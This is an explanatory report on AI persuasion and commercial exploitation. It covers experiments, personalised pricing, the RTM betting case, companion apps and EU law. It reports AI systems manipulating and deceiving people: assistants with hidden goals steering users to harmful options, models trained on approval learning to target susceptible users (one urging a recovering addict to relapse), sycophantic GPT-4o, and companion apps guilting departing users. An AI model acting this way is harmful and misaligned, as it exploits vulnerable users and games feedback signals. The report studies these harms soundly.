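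Personalising a message can make it less persuasive if the profile is wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in only one study, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. If a correct profile brought in two extra donations per hundred people and a wrong one lost three, personalising would increase donations only when more than 60% of the profiles were correct. The rough trait scores that Chiron infers from people's writing might not be that accurate.

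There is still little evidence for the popular fear that AI systems are more persuasive when they know the person. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study among those it reviewed that explicitly used personalisation. Measuring trust instead of behaviour can also mislead. In the experiments in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality changed how much people trusted it, but did not consistently change what they donated.

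### Better than professional persuaders

It has become much clearer whether AI can sway people at all. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems by 4.6 points more than that.

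The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI's replies averaged 294 words and started almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

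This is strong evidence that the AI's advantage comes from how much information it can supply. If the advantage came mainly from a deeper understanding of the other person, the AI should have kept much of it when its messages were shorter.

In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children, so the effect isn't limited to opinions. But Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and giving to a charity isn't a good test of that.

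### When nobody asks about politics

Almost all of these results come from people paid to discuss a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A crude real example had already occurred in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

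The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. This version could raise the subject only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Others used the normal chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

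| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Estimated shift in a vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The main problem was a lack of openings to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden group had seen it mentioned. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

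Lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, though. If the instructions affected only the 60% who saw a mention, the effect on those people was about 0.034/0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of an open conversation. A passing remark apparently persuades people much less than a sustained argument. But the comparison favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately. In the large British experiment, only 36% to 42% of the initial effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

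The chatbot in this experiment had more opportunity than most to gather information about its users. It talked with them for weeks, and participants who already used another AI system could import a summary of their preferences. Velez and colleagues didn't vary this information, so they can't tell how much it mattered, but it clearly wasn't enough to make hidden political persuasion powerful.

### When the user asks for advice

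Shoppers raise the subject themselves, which removes the main obstacle to hidden persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a random choice would be a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The chat versions of the experiment used five leading models.

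| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Put them near the top of search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid the attempt | 40.7% | 9.5% |

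The last column shows the average share of the books people named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero. The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the effect. Hiding the attempt to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive, but its rate was still nearly double that for search results.

Whether the shoppers lost anything is less clear. When offered a dollar in place of the book, people in the persuasion groups kept their books about as often as anyone else. After they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by about 5 percentage points. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. A seller could use the same method to promote bad books, but this experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

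### An assistant with a hidden goal

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, steered people towards options that were bad for them, although the decisions were hypothetical. The 233 participants considered either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that probably didn't exist and one with hidden subscription costs.

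Participants rated the four options, discussed them with an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The first version of the assistant tried to help. The second had a hidden goal of promoting one harmful option. The third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as inducing guilt or creating false urgency.

| Result | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
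|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: ended up favouring the good option | 48.4% | 14.9% | 15.8% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: ended up favouring the good option | 65.8% | 36.9% | 39.8% |

These figures come from the detailed results. In the paper's abstract, the figures for purchases are instead 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden goal.

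The count of people who moved to a harmful option includes those who switched from another harmful one, so the rows about the good option measure the damage better. These rows add up the two categories of people who ended with the good option as their favourite. By that measure, the hidden goal cut good purchasing decisions by more than two-thirds.

Most people didn't mention signs of an ulterior motive in their written comments. For purchases, 5 of the 38 people with the second assistant did, as did 11 of the 38 with the third. For emotional problems, the figures were 3 of 37 and 4 of 41, respectively. The researchers didn't ask about hidden motives directly, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Still, more than three-quarters of the people in every group found their assistant helpful.

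The list of tactics made little difference to people's choices, and for purchases it may have made the manipulation easier to notice. All three assistants, including the neutral one, received the participant's scores on a short personality test, so the experiment can't show whether knowing the person helped, which a version without those scores would have shown.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of tests, which Google DeepMind ran on Gemini 3 Pro. In these tests, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India discussed public policy, finance or health, and then had a chance to commit money to their choice. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the results differed between topics and countries. How often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict its success, which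 fits the small effect of tactics in Sabour's experiment.

Neither experiment settles Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about self-interest. Sabour's participants had nothing to lose, and the experiment included no trained human manipulator for comparison.

### Changing the explanation instead of the advice

An AI adviser can also influence a decision through the reasons it gives. In a 2024 paper, *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin used a model of human behaviour to choose those reasons. They studied four yes-or-no judgements: whether someone earns over $50,000, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a text is politically biased, and whether it is toxic. Participants saw an AI system's recommendation and a chart of how much each feature of the case counted for or against that recommendation.

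The researchers first collected 15 decisions from each of 272 people and trained a small neural network to predict them from the case *x*, the recommendation *m* and the explanation *e*. Its predictions were correct between 65% and 79% of the time, depending on the task. The paper's main results don't include a comparison with simply predicting that people will always follow the recommendation, which might have done nearly as well.

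A second program then looked for a new explanation *e*′ that minimised

−ln *P*(target decision | *x*, *m*, *e*′),

while the contributions in *e*′ still added up to support the original recommendation. Suppose the system predicts that a woman earns over $50,000, and lists her job as +0.4, her education as +0.2 and her working hours as −0.1, for a total of +0.5. Changing these to +0.3, +0.1 and −0.35 leaves a total of +0.05. The explanation still supports the recommendation, but it gives the reader a strong reason to doubt it.

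The aim of the adversarial test was to make people treat a group unfairly, for example by judging that men earn more than $50,000 and women don't. The researchers measured the gap in error rates between groups in two ways for each of the four tasks, and compared it with the gap when people saw explanations from two standard methods. Unfairness rose significantly on one measure in the income, reoffending and political bias tasks, with weaker evidence of a rise in the toxicity task. The paper shows the sizes of these changes only in charts.

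Participants showed no sign of finding the altered explanations strange, and rated them about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the study could have missed small differences. When the researchers used the same method to steer people towards the decision most likely to be correct, accuracy improved in three of the four tasks.

The behaviour model had no information about the person making the decision. It learned how people in general respond to explanations, and that was enough to bias their judgement. The chess odds bots also exploited average behaviour.

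Language models can write explanations in ordinary prose, which gives a manipulator more freedom than a chart does. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave more than 200 people AI answers that came with either an honest explanation or a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer. Participants trusted the two almost equally. The wrong answers were most convincing when they resembled expert advice, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Trust fell gradually when people repeatedly caught the errors.

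In the same experiment, younger, less educated and more trusting participants were more easily misled. Knowing someone's age or education could therefore help a manipulator decide whom to approach, though it may do little to help them word an argument.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

A model can learn to single out users to manipulate even if nobody tells it to. Companies often train chatbots on users' approval, such as thumbs-up clicks, and the makers of companion apps have a reason to reward whatever keeps people talking. If some users approve of flattery or harmful advice, the training rewards the model for giving it to those users.

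Suppose 98% of users approve of a helpful reply 80% of the time and a harmful but pleasing one 20% of the time. The other 2% approve of the helpful reply 60% of the time and the harmful one 95% of the time.

| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Helps everyone | 79.6% |
| Gives everyone the harmful reply | 21.5% |
| Gives the harmful reply only to the susceptible 2% | 80.3% |

Training for approval favours the third strategy if the model can tell the two kinds of user apart. The gain is only 0.7 percentage points, so a company that tracked only the average would see a slight improvement and no sign of harm.

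*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that models do learn this strategy. The researchers trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as therapy-style conversations and booking help. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. In one conversation, a model encouraged a user who was recovering from addiction to take the drug again. Extra safety training and a second model that filtered out bad replies helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation.

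The users were language models playing parts, and may have shown clearer signs of susceptibility than real people do. Real users' approval is also only one of several things companies train for. The experiment shows that the incentive exists and that a model can learn to act on it, but not how often this happens in practice.

A milder version of this happened in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company says it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in tests before release, and users who tried it early seemed to like it. OpenAI did not report that the model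 had treated susceptible users differently.

Real users also seem to favour conversations that may be bad for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might be distorting people's beliefs or replacing their judgement. Severe cases made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings without correcting for this would be rewarding potentially harmful behaviour.

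Neither case shows a deployed model singling out vulnerable people, as the simulated experiment did. A company could test for this by sending its model the same request with and without signs that the user is lonely, unwell or easily led, and comparing the advice.

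## Prices, betting offers and apps: exploitation in commercial use

Shops, betting companies and app makers have an advantage over researchers who study persuasion, because their customers arrive ready to spend and they can see from sales records which offers worked. A company can send an offer to some customers but not others, compare what the two groups spend, and train a model on the results without having to understand why the offer worked.

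### One price or three

A seller using personalised pricing charges people different prices for the same thing, based on data about each of them. Suppose three people might buy a piece of software that costs nothing to copy. Anna would pay up to £10, Ben up to £20 and Carla up to £30. The best single price is £20, which Ben and Carla would pay, so the seller takes £40. A price of £10 or £30 would bring in only £30.

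In the table, a buyer's benefit is their limit minus the price. A seller who knew every buyer's limit could charge each of them exactly that and take £60, leaving the buyers with no benefit. A seller with rougher estimates would charge a little less, to be safe.

| Buyer | Limit | Benefit at a single price of £20 | Personalised price | Benefit at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | £10 | £0 (doesn't buy) | £8 | £2 |
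| Ben | £20 | £0 | £18 | £2 |
| Carla | £30 | £10 | £26 | £4 |
| Total | £60 | £10 | £52 | £8 |

Anna can now buy the software and Ben pays less for it, so two of the three are better off. But Carla loses £6, and the buyers' total benefit, which economists call consumer surplus, falls from £10 to £8. The seller gains £12.

Sellers have to leave a margin below their estimate of a buyer's limit, because pricing £2 above the limit loses the whole sale and pricing £2 below it loses only £2. Suppose a model can predict only that the limit is equally likely to be £15 or £25. Charging £15 always brings in £15, while charging £25 brings in an average of £12.50 and charging £20, the average limit, brings in only £10. The seller does best to charge £15, which saves £10 for a buyer who would have paid £25, so bad predictions give buyers some protection.

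### What a recruitment site could have earned

The best-known field test is by Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*. They acknowledge in their 2017 working paper that they worked with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs. They first offered customers random prices, then used machine learning to estimate how different customers responded to price, and tested the resulting personalised prices.

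Charging everyone the most profitable single price would have raised profit by 55%. Personalising the prices raised expected profit by a further 19%, for a total gain of 86% over the original price. So nearly two-thirds of the gain came from learning how customers responded on average, which needed an experiment but no predictions about individuals.

As in the example, most customers (over 60%) benefited from personalisation, but total consumer surplus fell. Dubé and Misra add that customers' welfare might rise if you give more weight to those who benefit least.

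However, they compared personalised prices with the most profitable single price, which was higher than the price ZipRecruiter had been charging. A customer who gains in this comparison could still pay more than before the experiment. If the software seller had originally charged everyone £12, Ben would be worse off paying £18, although he would count as a winner compared with paying £20.

A study of ride-hailing found similar results with an economic model instead of a field test. According to Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, prices based on each rider's sensitivity to cost and waiting time would raise the platform's profit by about 8% and drivers' profits by 13%, compared with uniform pricing. Consumer surplus would fall by 2% to 3%, though 62.5% of riders would be better off. Riders willing to pay more for a shorter wait would bear most of the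 burden. Prices based only on sensitivity to waiting time would raise the platform's profit by just 1% and leave consumer surplus unchanged.

Companies use results like these to defend personalised pricing. The CCIA, an American association of technology companies, argues that the practice mostly means offering discounts to customers who would otherwise leave. These customers often have lower incomes, so the CCIA says the practice can make prices fairer. It also points out that Dubé and Misra's algorithm did not come close to identifying what each customer would pay.

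This defence is reasonable when people are sensitive to price because their budgets are tight. But a pricing model learns who will pay more, and some of those people can't afford to. They may accept a high price because their boiler has broken in January, or because they don't know how to compare prices. Also, ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, which probably compare prices more carefully than most households do.

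### Do companies really do this?

It is much harder to find out how many companies tailor prices to individual customers. In January 2025, the American consumer regulator, the FTC (2025), published its staff's first findings on what it calls surveillance pricing. The information came from six companies that supply pricing tools or advise on them, including Mastercard and McKinsey, according to *FTC Report Examines Surveillance Pricing and Its Impact on Consumers* (Today's General Counsel, 2025).

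The staff found that sellers could use someone's precise location or browsing history to set their price. MLex's *Wide range of personal data used to set individualized consumer prices* (2025) adds that the data range from mouse movements to the products people leave unbought in an online basket. An abandoned basket suggests to the seller that the price was just above the shopper's limit.

These findings show what the tools can do, but they are weak evidence of what shops charge. The law firm BCLP notes in *Will This Be on the Exam?* (2025) that the staff paper discusses only hypothetical uses. The FTC's commissioners voted 3–2 to release the paper, and the *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) criticises the outgoing majority for rushing out what staff had learned from a couple of months of documents. The agency also asked for evidence on whether companies use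 similar methods to set workers' pay, which would mean looking for the lowest wage each person will accept.

Pricing by group is easier to document. *Incident 1428* (2026), in the AI Incident Database, is mainly about the betting case discussed below, but it also links to a 2015 case in which the dating app Tinder offered higher prices to older users. To set prices this way, a company needs only the user's age and a guess about how much older people will pay.

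People can easily mistake a random price test for individual pricing, as a more recent case shows. In December 2025, two American non-profit organisations, Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative, published an investigation in which hundreds of volunteers checked prices on the grocery service Instacart. Prices for the same item differed between shoppers by as much as 23%. Instacart said the tests were random and did not use personal data, and it ended them later that month. The investigation did not show that the prices depended on who the shoppers were.

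A seller who tests prices at random isn't predicting what each shopper will pay, so shoppers who get a high price overpay without the seller exploiting a pattern in their behaviour. But the seller can use the results to exploit people later. Dubé and Misra also started with random prices before personalising them, and a shop that records who buys at each price has the same kind of data.

Outsiders could tell the two practices apart with a simple experiment. They could give 100 accounts a history of buying expensive brands and another 100 a history of buying cheap ones, then check the same prices at the same moment. If random tests make prices vary with a standard deviation of 5%, the difference between the two groups' averages would have a standard error of

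5% × √(1/100 + 1/100) ≈ 0.7%.

A gap of 2% would therefore be good evidence that the purchase history affected the price. The experiment would also have to include coupons, because a shop can show everyone the same price and send a discount to only some of them.

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act requires businesses that use a customer's personal data to set a price by algorithm to display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". Exceptions include some financial companies and subscription discounts. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. Retailers challenged the law as compelled speech, but a federal judge dismissed their case in October 2025, and the law took effect that November. In January 2026 the attorney general asked Instacart for information about its pricing and its compliance with the law.

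Customers can't tell from the notice whether they are paying more or less than other people, or which data affected the price. Anna and Carla would see the same words, although Anna gets a discount and Carla pays extra. The law doesn't ban personalised prices, so its effect depends on whether the notice makes people compare prices elsewhere. In the previous section's e-book experiment, a warning and labels hardly reduced the chatbot's influence.

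### A gambler and 500 data points

Betting is a clearer case of possible harm because the company earns what its customers lose. The most detailed public account comes from a court case that a man with a gambling problem, known as RTM, brought against the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming. The case covers 2017 to early 2019, so the technology is older than most of the language models in this report.

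Sky kept about 500 data points on each customer's behaviour, such as their favourite time of day for gambling, and updated them continuously, according to Computer Weekly's *High Court: Sky Betting ‘parasitic’ in targeting problem gambler*. The marketing team used this data to group customers and to build propensity models, which estimate how likely someone is to do a particular thing.

Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling* describes models that a gambling company used to target its marketing. One estimated whether a customer who bet on sport outside matches would also bet during them, so that marketers could encourage those most likely to respond. Another predicted which bingo players would try side games. The company also monitored how customers responded to its campaigns, which created what the High Court called something of a continuous feedback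 loop.

RTM played several of Sky's products for long periods and responded to marketing even while playing, according to the judge's findings reported in Bailiwick Express' *Gambling company breached rules with parasitic email targeting*. The models labelled him "high value", and he received a stream of emails offering bonuses and new games. He reportedly lost more than £45,000 over ten years.

Sky also had a system that stopped marketing to at-risk customers, but it never classed RTM as risky enough. The judge found that RTM could not have reached its financial triggers, even when he was gambling all the money he could get. A fixed loss threshold misses people with modest incomes, because they run out of money before they reach it. Comparing losses with income would catch more of them, but the company would need to know what its customers earn.

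A marketing model can single out people with gambling problems without any information about addiction. Suppose 30 of a company's 1,000 customers have a gambling problem and lose £400 a month each, while the others lose £20. An offer costs the company £5 a person and increases everyone's losses that month by 10%. The company gains £35 from each customer with a gambling problem and loses £3 on each of the others, so a model that selects customers by predicted profit would send the offer only to those 30.

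| Who receives the offer | Company's gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Everyone | −£1,860 |
| The 970 other customers | −£2,910 |
| The 30 problem gamblers | +£1,050 |

A system trained to maximise profit would learn to send the offer only to the 30 biggest losers. Its predictions wouldn't have to be very accurate, because the company gains £35 from each problem gambler it reaches and loses £3 on each of the others. The offer is profitable as long as more than about 8% of recipients are problem gamblers. According to Computer Weekly, Sky's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive customers might also be among those most at risk.

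RTM says the marketing made him gamble and lose more. That is plausible, but his own records can't prove it, because heavy gambling also brought him more marketing. Comparing him with similar customers randomly chosen to receive no offers would separate the two effects. The High Court ruled first on whether Sky had acted lawfully and left compensation for later.

### What counts as consent

In January 2025 the High Court ruled for RTM. Data protection law required Sky to have his consent for its marketing emails and its use of cookies, small files that record what someone does online. He had clicked the relevant buttons, but the judge found that his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely, even though he had wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it. Companies that defend personalised offers by saying that customers respond well to them face the same difficulty, because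 a strong response can be a symptom of a gambling problem.

In April 2026, the Court of Appeal overturned the decision. *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026) holds that the test of consent is objective, so the customer's private state of mind is irrelevant. The company must show that the customer did something that signified agreement, such as ticking a box, and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Courts judge this by what the company told the customer, what choice it offered, and the general relationship between them.

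The court started from the wording of the legislation, which defines consent as an outward sign of someone's wishes, and found that earlier European rulings supported this reading. It also considered the practical consequences of the High Court's approach, under which even the best consent form could fail because of an addiction the company had no way of knowing about. Sellers of alcohol would face the same problem, as would a company whose customer ticked a box because a blackmailer had told them to. Sky and the data protection regulator suggested a compromise, in which an addiction would count if the company knew or should have known about it. The court rejected this too, partly because a judge would have to decide both whether the customer had a condition that impaired their ability to consent and whether the company knew about it.

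The judges also found no evidence that Sky had used cookies to personalise the direct marketing RTM complained about, contrary to the popular account of the case. Sky had built its customer profiles mainly from transactions. Refusing cookies would therefore have given RTM little protection, because a betting company has to record its customers' bets.

The Court of Appeal said RTM's case had to go back to the High Court, where his claims that Sky used his data unfairly are still unresolved. It suggested that using someone's data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that something had overborne their will. Sky had conceded at the trial that a betting company couldn't rely on its own commercial interests to justify marketing to someone it had grounds to know was a problem gambler. In September 2026, the Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal on part of his case. Its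 case summary, *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), lists whether consent has a subjective element as one of the issues he raised.

If the objective test survives, much will depend on what a company should have known. A company that can predict which customers will bet during a match may struggle to argue that it couldn't have noticed a customer whose betting was out of control. But predicting who will accept an offer is easier than diagnosing a disorder, because the company has a record of every acceptance but rarely learns who has been diagnosed.

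The High Court gave considerable weight to that difficulty in another case in November 2026. The family of Luke Ashton, who died in 2021, claimed that the operator of the betting site Betfair had negligently failed to intervene in his gambling. Andrews (2026) explains in *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care* that an operator owes a duty only if psychiatric injury is foreseeable. Foreseeability would probably require notice of a diagnosis, or behaviour so extreme that it showed a total lack of control. The judge dismissed the claim because the injury was not foreseeable and the evidence didn't establish that Ashton had a gambling disorder. Andrews writes for the chambers of two of the operator's barristers.

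A rule that bases liability on notice could discourage companies from looking closely for risk, since a better risk model might give them the knowledge that makes them liable. Regulators can counter this by requiring companies to look for risk. The judge in the Ashton case stressed that gambling regulation covers a much wider range of harm than negligence law, and that courts shouldn't take over the regulator's job.

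Sky rejected the original High Court ruling and said it had made significant changes to its controls over the previous six years. The data protection regulator separately reprimanded the company in 2024 for using advertising cookies without consent, but found no evidence that it had deliberately targeted vulnerable gamblers. As the example of the 30 customers shows, marketing can target vulnerable gamblers even if the company doesn't intend it to.

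### Apps that don't want to say goodbye

Companion apps, which let users chat with an artificial friend or partner, earn money from attention and subscriptions. Some have millions of active users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye. Users often say goodbye before closing the app, which gives it a clear signal that they are about to leave.

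The researchers identified six tactics that the apps used when users said goodbye, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss. On the apps that used them, the tactics appeared in replies to more than a third of farewells. One wellness app in the study used none, so an app can evidently hold a friendly conversation without them.

In experiments, the tactics made people stay longer and write more. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that engagement after the goodbye rose by up to 14 times. Most people write very little after saying goodbye, so even an increase this large can mean only a few messages. If they would normally send one more message on every fourth occasion, a 14-fold increase would mean an average of three and a half. A company with millions of users might still value the extra minutes. However, the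 researchers also found that the tactics could make people feel manipulated and more inclined to leave the app for good.

The study doesn't show whether the commercial apps learned these tactics from data or someone wrote them by hand. The researchers could see the apps' replies but not their instructions or training. A developer might have told a character to be clingy, or the underlying language model might have learned this from romantic fiction. Training on how long users stay could also have rewarded clinginess, as training on approval rewarded manipulation in the previous section's simulated experiments. In their own experiments, the researchers chose the tactics.

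The goodbye tactics therefore show that emotional pressure can keep people talking, but not that an AI system discovered this by studying its users. They also require very little prediction, because an app only has to recognise a goodbye and can send everyone the same appeal.

### When manipulation breaks European law

Two bans in the European Union's AI Act cover some of these commercial uses. The bans have applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

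The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The technique must substantially impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The second covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation and materially distort the person's behaviour, even without a deceptive technique. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

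This requirement excludes most personalised prices. Carla pays £6 more than she would at a single price, but she knows what she is paying and can refuse. A lender that used a model to find desperate people and offer them ruinous loans would be much closer to falling under the second ban, because it would exploit their economic situation and could seriously harm them financially.

The Act doesn't cover Sky's treatment of RTM, which took place in Britain years before the bans existed. A similar case in the EU could meet the requirement of significant harm if the marketing had caused large losses. The claimant would still have to show that a gambling problem falls under one of the listed vulnerabilities. A serious disorder might count as a disability, but ordinary heavy gambling probably wouldn't. According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising,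 are not manipulative in themselves, so a betting company could argue that a bonus email is just advertising.

Companion apps have the opposite problem. A message that makes a user feel guilty for leaving looks manipulative, but a few extra minutes of conversation are hardly significant harm. The preamble allows for harm that builds up over time, which could matter for a lonely teenager who stays up late with the app every night. It also covers unintended harm, so a company could break the law with a tactic that nobody asked its model to learn.

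Regulators would need to know what users would have done without the message. The company may be the only one with that evidence, if it compared users who received the message with users who said goodbye without receiving it.
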